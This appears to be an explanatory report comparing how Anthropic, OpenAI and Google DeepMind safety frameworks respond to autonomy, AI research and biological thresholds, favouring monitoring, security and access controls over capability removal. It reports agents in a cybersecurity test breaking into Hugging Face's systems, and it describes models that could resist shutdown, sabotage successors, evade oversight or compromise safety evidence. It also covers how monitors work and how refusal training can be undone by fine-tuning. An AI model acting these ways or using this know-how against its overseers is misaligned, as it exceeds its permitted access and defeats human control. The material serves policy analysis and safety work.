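# Why frontier safety frameworks handle autonomy and AI research thresholds with controls rather than capability removal

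## What capability thresholds, controls and capability removal are

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer ties dangerous capability levels in its models to protective measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Their frameworks cover models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and models that could act for long periods without human direction or take over the work of AI research.

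Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can do an AI researcher's job, proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results about as well as the company's own staff. The developer can leave that ability in the model and guard it by protecting the model from theft, monitoring its work and limiting who may use it, or it can try to make the model unable to do research. All three companies have chosen to guard the ability in the case of autonomy and AI research. The change log of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states the general principle that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability." The frameworks also rely mainly on guarding for biological weapons, but researchers, and some developers in training their models, have gone further towards removing the ability in that area.

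### How a framework works

In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the structure as "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic put these safeguards in place for the relevant models in May 2025.

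OpenAI sets two capability levels in each area it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

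Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It has applied the safeguards in such cases anyway. Similarly, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

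Some developers also use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to use one to set a target for how well its safeguards must hold. A red team (people who attack the system on purpose) would then have to confirm before release that the safeguards met that target.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include measures for models in use, and eleven include measures to protect the model from theft. The paper has no heading for capability removal, but its category of deployment measures covers changes to the model itself, which could include removal.

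### Controls, refusal training and removal

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds to an input. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights using a very large body of text until the model predicts that text well. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to particular tasks or ways of answering through shorter training on chosen examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or fine-tune the model.

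Suppose at least one prompt can get a model to give correct, detailed steps for a hazardous laboratory procedure. An ordinary user has access to the model through the developer's app, a thief has copied the weights or is trying to, and an employee of the developer works with the model through internal tools.

A control leaves the procedure in the model and limits who can use it, what they can use it for, or what the model can access. Deployment controls do this while the model is in use. Anthropic (2026) has a plan from October 2024 on its policy page with four layers: access rules for different groups of users, classifiers (separate models that score questions and answers as they come in), slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Under such a plan, the ordinary user who asks for the procedure gets no answer,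 or an answer that breaks off. A biosecurity laboratory that the developer has vetted may get the full procedure, because the developer can relax the classifiers for that customer. The layers don't stop the thief, because they run on the developer's servers and the stolen copy runs elsewhere. How much they restrict staff depends largely on the tools staff use. Anthropic recognises that its internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products, so a developer worried about its own employees also needs internal rules and monitoring.

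Deployment controls can also restrict what the model can access. OpenAI's examples include limits on internet access, credentials and file systems. Under those limits, the model could still describe the procedure, but it could not order the materials.

Security controls protect a model's weights from theft or unauthorised change. They mostly affect the developer's staff, and ordinary users don't notice them. Anthropic planned to require approval from several people before anyone could access the weights, to make that access temporary, and to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, explains that the weights are worth protecting because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, all of which a thief can exploit.

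Developers often grade security controls on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, differ in the attackers that a system should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at SL1 can hold off amateurs, one at SL3 can hold off cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that has become the priority target of a nation state. SL2 falls between amateurs and syndicates, and Anthropic links SL4 to attackers with ample money and staff. Anthropic also quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Google DeepMind matched its own security levels to RAND's, and at its highest, roughly SL5, humans would generally have no access to the weights.

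Refusal training lies between controls and removal. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, which changes the weights but leaves the underlying ability recoverable. Ordinary users get a refusal unless a jailbreak works, but someone who steals the model can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Google DeepMind warned in its 2024 framework that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into a model. The framework offers no experiment in support, but the way developers test their models also suggests that the ability remains. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, which it may have to build specially. Staff who run that version can get answers that refusal training would block.

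OpenAI has also changed how it interprets refusals. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to run the same tests before and after adding safeguards, and to allow release based on the later score. In 2025 it dropped that approach and called it flawed. A model that refuses will do badly on a test of the laboratory procedure whether or not it knows the steps, so the developer cannot tell from the score what a determined attacker would find.

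Capability removal means producing model weights that lack an ability. With data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of the training data, for instance every paper that describes the procedure, so the model never learns it. Unlearning is further training meant to erase something the model has already learned. If either method succeeds, a jailbreak doesn't help the ordinary user, because the model can't supply the correct steps even when it stops refusing, and neither can the thief's copy. The thief can still attempt relearning, which means recovering the ability by fine-tuning the model on the missing material or supplying that material in the prompt. Removal also affects legitimate users. The vetted laboratory can no longer have its exemption, and staff who work on defences against the pathogen lose the model's help, unless the developer keeps an unfiltered version, which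 then needs its own controls.

An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework lists unlearning and data filtering, alongside refusal training, as illustrative safeguards against malicious users, and adds that many of the listed techniques need further research. The grouping makes sense for ordinary users, who cannot get a harmful procedure from the model either way, but refusal training and removal have very different effects once someone else holds the weights.

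Publishing a model's weights gives every user the same access as someone who stole them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and NTIA, a US government agency, points out that running a model locally limits the ability to monitor its use. The download doesn't include the developer's classifiers and account checks, so the only safeguards left are changes to the weights themselves. Refusal training is one such change, but it leaves the underlying capability in the model, where users can recover it.

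### Replication, long-range autonomy and AI research

An autonomy threshold is a capability threshold for acting over long periods without human direction, which includes a model copying and sustaining itself. An AI research threshold covers automating or greatly speeding up AI research and development, which is called "AI R&D", "ML R&D" or "AI self-improvement" in the frameworks. These abilities overlap but involve different dangers, and a model could have one without the others.

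Autonomous replication is a model's ability to keep itself running without its developer. Google DeepMind described a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on hardware it rents. OpenAI's definition includes resisting shutdown and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a major cyberattack, without a human directing the steps. A model with this ability could run the whole attack from the server where a criminal started it, without copying itself.

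A model can automate AI research without escaping or doing anything hostile. It might run experiments in the developer's own data centre, at the developer's request and while staff watch. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight practices can identify and reduce them. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. At the Critical level, AI research is fully automated. One sign would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

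Google DeepMind was also concerned about who else might obtain such a model. It reasoned that anyone with enough computing power could use a model that automates AI research to reach capabilities beyond all the other thresholds on its list. By that reasoning, someone who stole such a model might use it to build another that knows the hazardous laboratory procedure, even if the stolen model had never learned it.

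### From one autonomy category to several

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year, followed by OpenAI on 18 December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", and counts this as a success. Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, and the order of publication cannot show how much Anthropic's example mattered. At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies, and four more joined later.

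OpenAI at first put autonomy and AI research in a single category called "Model autonomy". Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, copy itself out past the company's existing security, or conduct AI research entirely on its own. A model that could copy itself and one that could do AI research on its own would therefore have received the same rating, although the first is dangerous outside the company and the second mostly inside it.

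In 2025 OpenAI divided the category. AI self-improvement kept its own thresholds and safeguards, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without yet setting High and Critical levels for them. OpenAI explained that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs different tests, and that its accounts of how the other two abilities would lead to harm were not yet mature enough. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

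Anthropic had moved in the same direction a little earlier. Its first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, which prompts more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that replication at the level first described did not require the stronger standard. The same revision added an AI research threshold, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Both companies therefore gave AI research its own firm threshold and stopped using replication as an automatic trigger.

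The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had separate levels for autonomy and for machine learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 revision, reports that the company has since merged its machine learning research domain with its misalignment domain, which covers the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

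## What the frameworks require at autonomy and AI research thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise it. None of these current frameworks requires a developer to remove autonomy or research skill from a model that has crossed a threshold. They call for tighter security, closer monitoring inside the company and evidence that the model isn't pursuing goals of its own, and in some cases for a halt or delay while the developer puts these measures in place. The companies differ a good deal in where they set the thresholds and how firmly they have committed to act.

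### Where the AI research thresholds lie

Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research ability, because current models are probably strongest there and because that ability is easier to assess than ability in other fields. It also reasons that faster AI research could by itself bring on every other threat in the policy very quickly.

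Either of two findings puts a model over the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is doing more of the research. To count as a doubling, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest stretch it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

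Anthropic illustrates doubling the rate of progress with an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a 9-fold "effective scaleup" (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one. Because growth compounds, that is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), not 18-fold. On these figures, if a company's computing power still only tripled, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to pass the test, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

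The July revision also settled a case raised in discussion, in which progress holds steady or slows, perhaps because chips become scarce, but is still much faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because whatever is holding progress back could keep offsetting AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize." Under this decision, a model could be responsible for half of a company's progress without meeting the doubling test if progress from other sources had fallen by half. Anthropic allows that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may make sense, but version 3.4 sets none for AI research.

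Google has two levels. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A model that could replace the researchers at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation level. Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence for both levels, because it doesn't expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. Google can't assume that about other dangerous abilities, since an attacker may try much harder than its testers to elicit them.

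OpenAI's High level probably comes earliest, when the model is as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineering assistant. Judged by speed alone, its Critical level comes later than Anthropic's threshold, because OpenAI looks for progress at five times its 2024 pace, while Anthropic looks for a doubling. In Anthropic's example figures, a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, so a year at five times that pace would bring a scale-up of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI would also rate a model Critical if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, so it could act before seeing that much acceleration.

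### Thresholds for autonomy and replication

The companies are less definite about models that act or spread on their own. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for abilities that meet five criteria: the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, it can be measured, the harm would be on a large enough scale, existing tools couldn't cause the same harm, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Autonomous replication doesn't yet meet them all, so it remains a research category. The only response OpenAI lists for it is to make it a tracked category. If testers found that a model could survive and copy itself, OpenAI would still have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards.

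The gap is smaller than it looks because OpenAI counts as replication only what a model can do without the abilities it tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by breaking into other people's servers, for example, would come under cybersecurity, which has its own thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI also lists a firmer response for long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on the safeguards against misalignment if the model has reached High or Critical in any tracked area.

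Anthropic dropped its automatic replication trigger in 2024, and its policy now covers autonomy through a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind models that AI companies use throughout their own work. Such a model could interfere with its successors' training or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

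This threshold depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. The same model might cross it as a research agent with wide access to the company's code, but not as a chatbot without access to anything important. A developer could therefore bring the model back under the threshold by removing its access without changing its abilities.

Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. It plans to describe its own models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to meet its own recommendation but gives no guarantee, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The Risk Reports follow earlier reports on sabotage risk. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised such a report for every later frontier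 model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

Google sets a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from its own internal use of the model. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Google may also accept the risk, leaving the model able to evade oversight, if it has good evidence that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

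### Security for the weights

Google recommends stronger security at its AI research levels than for any other ability in its framework. It recommends "security level 2+", which adds some measures to RAND's SL2, for the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation levels, SL3 for acceleration level 1, and SL4 for automation level 1. At SL3, Google may prevent any one person from accessing the model weights alone, harden its infrastructure and block ways of copying data out. At SL4, it may also isolate the weights, strengthen data-centre security and reduce the number of points open to attack.

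Google recommends less security for models that accelerate AI research than for models that can do all of a research team's work, because it expects a thief to gain less from them. It expects early acceleration to come from models built into a company's systems and workflows, which someone who steals only the weights would not get. This weighs against security measures that would slow Google's own research. A model that can do all of a team's work is worth much more to a thief on its own, since the thief could use it to build far more powerful models. Google accepts that preventing this may considerably reduce its own innovation. The same security also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems.

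Google recommends these security levels to the whole field and thinks they will have limited social value if other developers ignore them. It may accept weaker security on its own models if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. So Google could in principle publish the weights of a model at automation level 1, even though it recommends SL4 for that level.

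Anthropic also recommends security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research. A developer should be able to argue that using its products or stealing its weights will not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover employees, and Anthropic wants internal rules, compartmentalization and monitoring that even the chief executive could not bypass.

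In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard at the time had to withstand. It explained that the danger at its lower AI research threshold generally did not depend on theft and came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The 2026 recommendation covers both theft and sabotage. Anthropic's own commitment is to fund and complete "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers. This is weaker than a promise to reach SL4, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

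OpenAI lists only security safeguards for models at its High level for self-improvement. For models at High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale. The security standard is the same in both cases and includes limiting access to people whose jobs require it, having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and regular checks by outside auditors. OpenAI refers to general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security in any industry, and doesn't give a RAND level.

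OpenAI says the list is short because High is an early milestone. By then it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical. OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys any model at High, and a model with long-range autonomy would need the misalignment report as well. But the self-improvement entry has no specific requirement for how the company's own researchers use a model that speeds up AI research, even though they are the people most likely to use it.

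### Monitoring inside the company

Anthropic has the most detailed plan for internal use. It aims for what it calls "eyes on everything", in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and has AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, meaning both employees and AI models. The systems would also look for training data or methods that conflict with Anthropic's constitution, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave.

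Anthropic also plans to assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically. The assessments will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and exercises in which staff try to defeat the company's own auditing methods. Anthropic also wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

Once AI systems do much of the research, they may also do much of the analysis that the company uses to judge whether those systems are safe. Anthropic warns that such systems might be very good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence, and recommends that developers consider whether much of the key evidence has been compromised. A developer that used one model to read another's logs would also have to consider whether the model reading the logs had compromised the evidence.

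Anthropic plans to publish its findings in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly available model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to add significantly to the risks already reported. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still depend largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

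Google requires a review before any external release or "high-risk internal deployments" of a model at either AI research level. Staff must present a safety case, and the responsible body must find the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards may include limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, audits and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. For misuse, Google requires such a review only before external deployment. It explains that severe harm from AI research ability can come from different kinds of deployment, and a model doing research for Google could cause such harm without being released.

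OpenAI's recent practice goes well beyond the self-improvement entry in its 2025 framework. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it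 was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

By November, OpenAI had extended this to all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also introduced safety cases, and safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI adopted these measures mainly because of its models' hacking skills, but the measures apply to agents that work inside the company for long periods, as a model automating AI research would.

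### Halts and delays

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level for self-improvement until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same clause applies to the other two tracked categories. OpenAI can end the halt without changing the model, though the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards to be in place while development continues. The framework does not describe what the Critical controls would be, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical.

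Astra is the only model that OpenAI has rated Critical so far, and it received the rating for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, the company disclosed that after the Hugging Face incident it had begun a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

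The halt was partial, and smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. OpenAI focused on limiting what users could get from Astra rather than making the model worse at hacking. The version OpenAI tested with expanded access scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and it planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later.

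Since the clause has the same wording for self-improvement, a Critical finding there would probably lead to a similar mix of delay and new controls, though the controls would have to differ. Refusals and customer checks were central to Astra's release because a criminal could misuse its hacking skills. They would do little about a model speeding up AI research at OpenAI's own request, so the company would have to rely much more on its internal safeguards.

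Google has no equivalent halt. When a model reaches an AI research level, the review of deployment safeguards applies to external release and high-risk internal use but "not further development". Further training depends only on whether Google considers the weights secure enough. Google could therefore keep improving a model that automates its research while staff are still working on the safety case for using it.

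Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. Its 2023 policy, as Anthropic summarised it in May 2025, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, because a careful developer that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has committed to delay in two situations that involve a model past the AI research threshold:

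- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

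Neither commitment applies when a less careful competitor is close behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases but does not promise one. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

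Outside its framework, OpenAI has discussed not creating the most dangerous form of the ability at all. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's view that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." On 30 November 2026, the company went further, proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it") from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, starting with proof that they could monitor their systems well enough. The limits would rise as safety measures improved.

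Such a limit would restrict capability more directly than anything in the three frameworks. It would hold back a model's general intelligence, whereas capability removal is meant to take out a chosen ability and leave the others intact. The limit is a proposal to the industry, and OpenAI has not yet made it a rule for its own models.

### Inability as a safety argument

All three companies accept that a model can be safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. Google considers the risk from any model below every level in its framework acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to severe harm. Anthropic allows a developer to rely heavily on "capability limitations" in its argument against sabotage, as long as the risk has only just become plausible. OpenAI's appendix on misaligned models pairs each claim that could support a safety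 argument with examples of safeguards.

| Claim about the model | Safeguards that OpenAI gives as examples |
| --- | --- |
| It is not capable of carrying out the harm on its own | "Not applicable", because the claim depends on testing what the model can do |
| It applies human values in new situations | Training on values, and methods to detect or control deception |
| It follows instructions that rule out the harm | Training to follow instructions, with rules that cover the routes to harm |
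| People and monitoring systems would catch a harmful action | AI monitors, human approval of actions, and logs that nobody can edit |
| It has no means of carrying out the harm | Limits on internet access, credentials, files and stored memory |

In the first row, OpenAI may cite a model's lack of autonomy if testers find it, but OpenAI doesn't list any method for making a model lack autonomy. If the next model passes the autonomy tests, OpenAI can no longer make this claim, and its safety argument has to rest on the other four rows.

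Anthropic's recommendations develop similarly. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to include restrictions on access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage. It keeps one argument from inability, which is that tests show the models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, generally meaning sabotage that nobody notices. Whether sabotage goes unnoticed depends partly on the people and systems watching the model, so a developer could make the model unable to do this kind of harm by monitoring it better. OpenAI's last row is similar, since a model without credentials or internet access cannot do many things it knows how to do.

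Once a model has gained a capability, then, both companies would try to reproduce some of the protection its earlier inability provided by limiting its opportunities to use the capability. Neither proposes removing it. These limits are less secure in one respect, because they depend on people configuring them correctly. If an employee configures permissions badly, a model that is able to plan a long attack might succeed, whereas a model that has never had that ability would still fail.

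OpenAI's appendix doesn't rule out removal at the self-improvement threshold. It lists unlearning and data filtering among the safeguards against malicious users, and that list applies to a High level in any tracked category, including self-improvement. OpenAI adds that safeguards from the list may also support the case that a developer has guarded against a misaligned model. A developer following the appendix could therefore try to remove knowledge from a model that had reached the threshold. But OpenAI describes the purpose of removal as erasing "specific risk-enabling knowledge", and gives no example of erasing the ability to plan, write code or run experiments.

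There is no clear sign that other developers take a different approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and has no heading for capability removal at any threshold. But a survey with such broad headings could miss a single sentence in one company's framework, so it is weaker evidence about those four companies than the full texts are about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

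## What the frameworks require at biological and chemical thresholds

At their biological thresholds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google call for refusals or classifiers, user checks, monitoring and protection of the weights, rather than removal of biological knowledge. OpenAI mentions data filtering and unlearning, but as options in every area it tracks. Biological and chemical weapons look like the best case for capability removal, because much of the danger lies in what a model knows, and a developer could conceivably leave the dangerous papers out of the training data without making the model worse at writing or arithmetic. The clearest examples of removal, though, come from specialised biological models built by other organisations.

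### Where the biological and chemical thresholds lie

Anthropic has two thresholds. The lower one covers help with known types of weapon for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic compares the model's help with what the best AI models of 2023 could offer. An earlier threshold, added in March 2025, referred to state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the current one in May 2026 to better match the danger it has in mind.

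A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical level if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The second ability would require autonomy as well as biological knowledge, so OpenAI's categories overlap here.

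OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. It also tests whether a model can use outside tools, for example to order materials online. Because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as an indication for the whole biological and chemical category.

Google has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google has no separate level for well-funded experts, so a model that helped only those experts design a new weapon could cross Anthropic's higher threshold without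 reaching Google's critical level.

OpenAI handles nuclear and radiological weapons separately, as a research category. It argues that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are hard to obtain, and that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

Companies sometimes apply the biological safeguards before they know a model has crossed the threshold. In *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI says it treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

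All these thresholds describe abilities, so a developer could avoid triggering the safeguards by building a model that lacks the ability. Refusal training would not achieve this at OpenAI, which tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Data filtering would achieve it if it kept that version below the High level. OpenAI also expects its testers to consider what attackers could do with their likely access to the model, including fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the weights. A filtered open-weight model would therefore have to stay below the threshold after fine-tuning. None of the three companies asks for capability removal to stay below a threshold, but their rules allow it.

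### Safeguards for models in use

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks through its own red-teaming, bug bounties for outsiders who find them, and intelligence on what attackers are doing. It may change the details if the new measures are at least as robust.

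Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry is less specific. A developer should make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can restrict the model's behaviour, detect and act on violations quickly, or both, as long as jailbreaks are unlikely to defeat these measures reliably and for long. A model that knows a dangerous laboratory procedure can meet this standard if its safeguards work.

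At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses of its models, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. Extending the classifiers will probably also block more legitimate biology, which would make exemptions for trusted users more important. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even a well-funded, well-staffed group would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably.

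OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with High capability outside the company. The safeguards must address every plausible known route to severe harm, and OpenAI can support its case that they do with one or more of three claims about users.

| Claim | Safeguards that OpenAI gives as examples | Tests that OpenAI gives as examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users cannot get the harmful ability out of the model | Refusal training, unlearning or data filtering, direct changes to the model's internal activity as it answers, and training against jailbreaks | Red-teaming, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, and public jailbreak bounties |
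| Monitoring stops misuse before it causes too much harm | Models that detect harmful requests, automatic blocking, human investigators and bans | Attempts to evade each monitor or open many accounts unnoticed, and the time staff take to fix a known jailbreak |
| The people with access will not misuse the model | Identity checks, trusted customers and gradual release to wider groups | Close monitoring for abuse as more people gain access |

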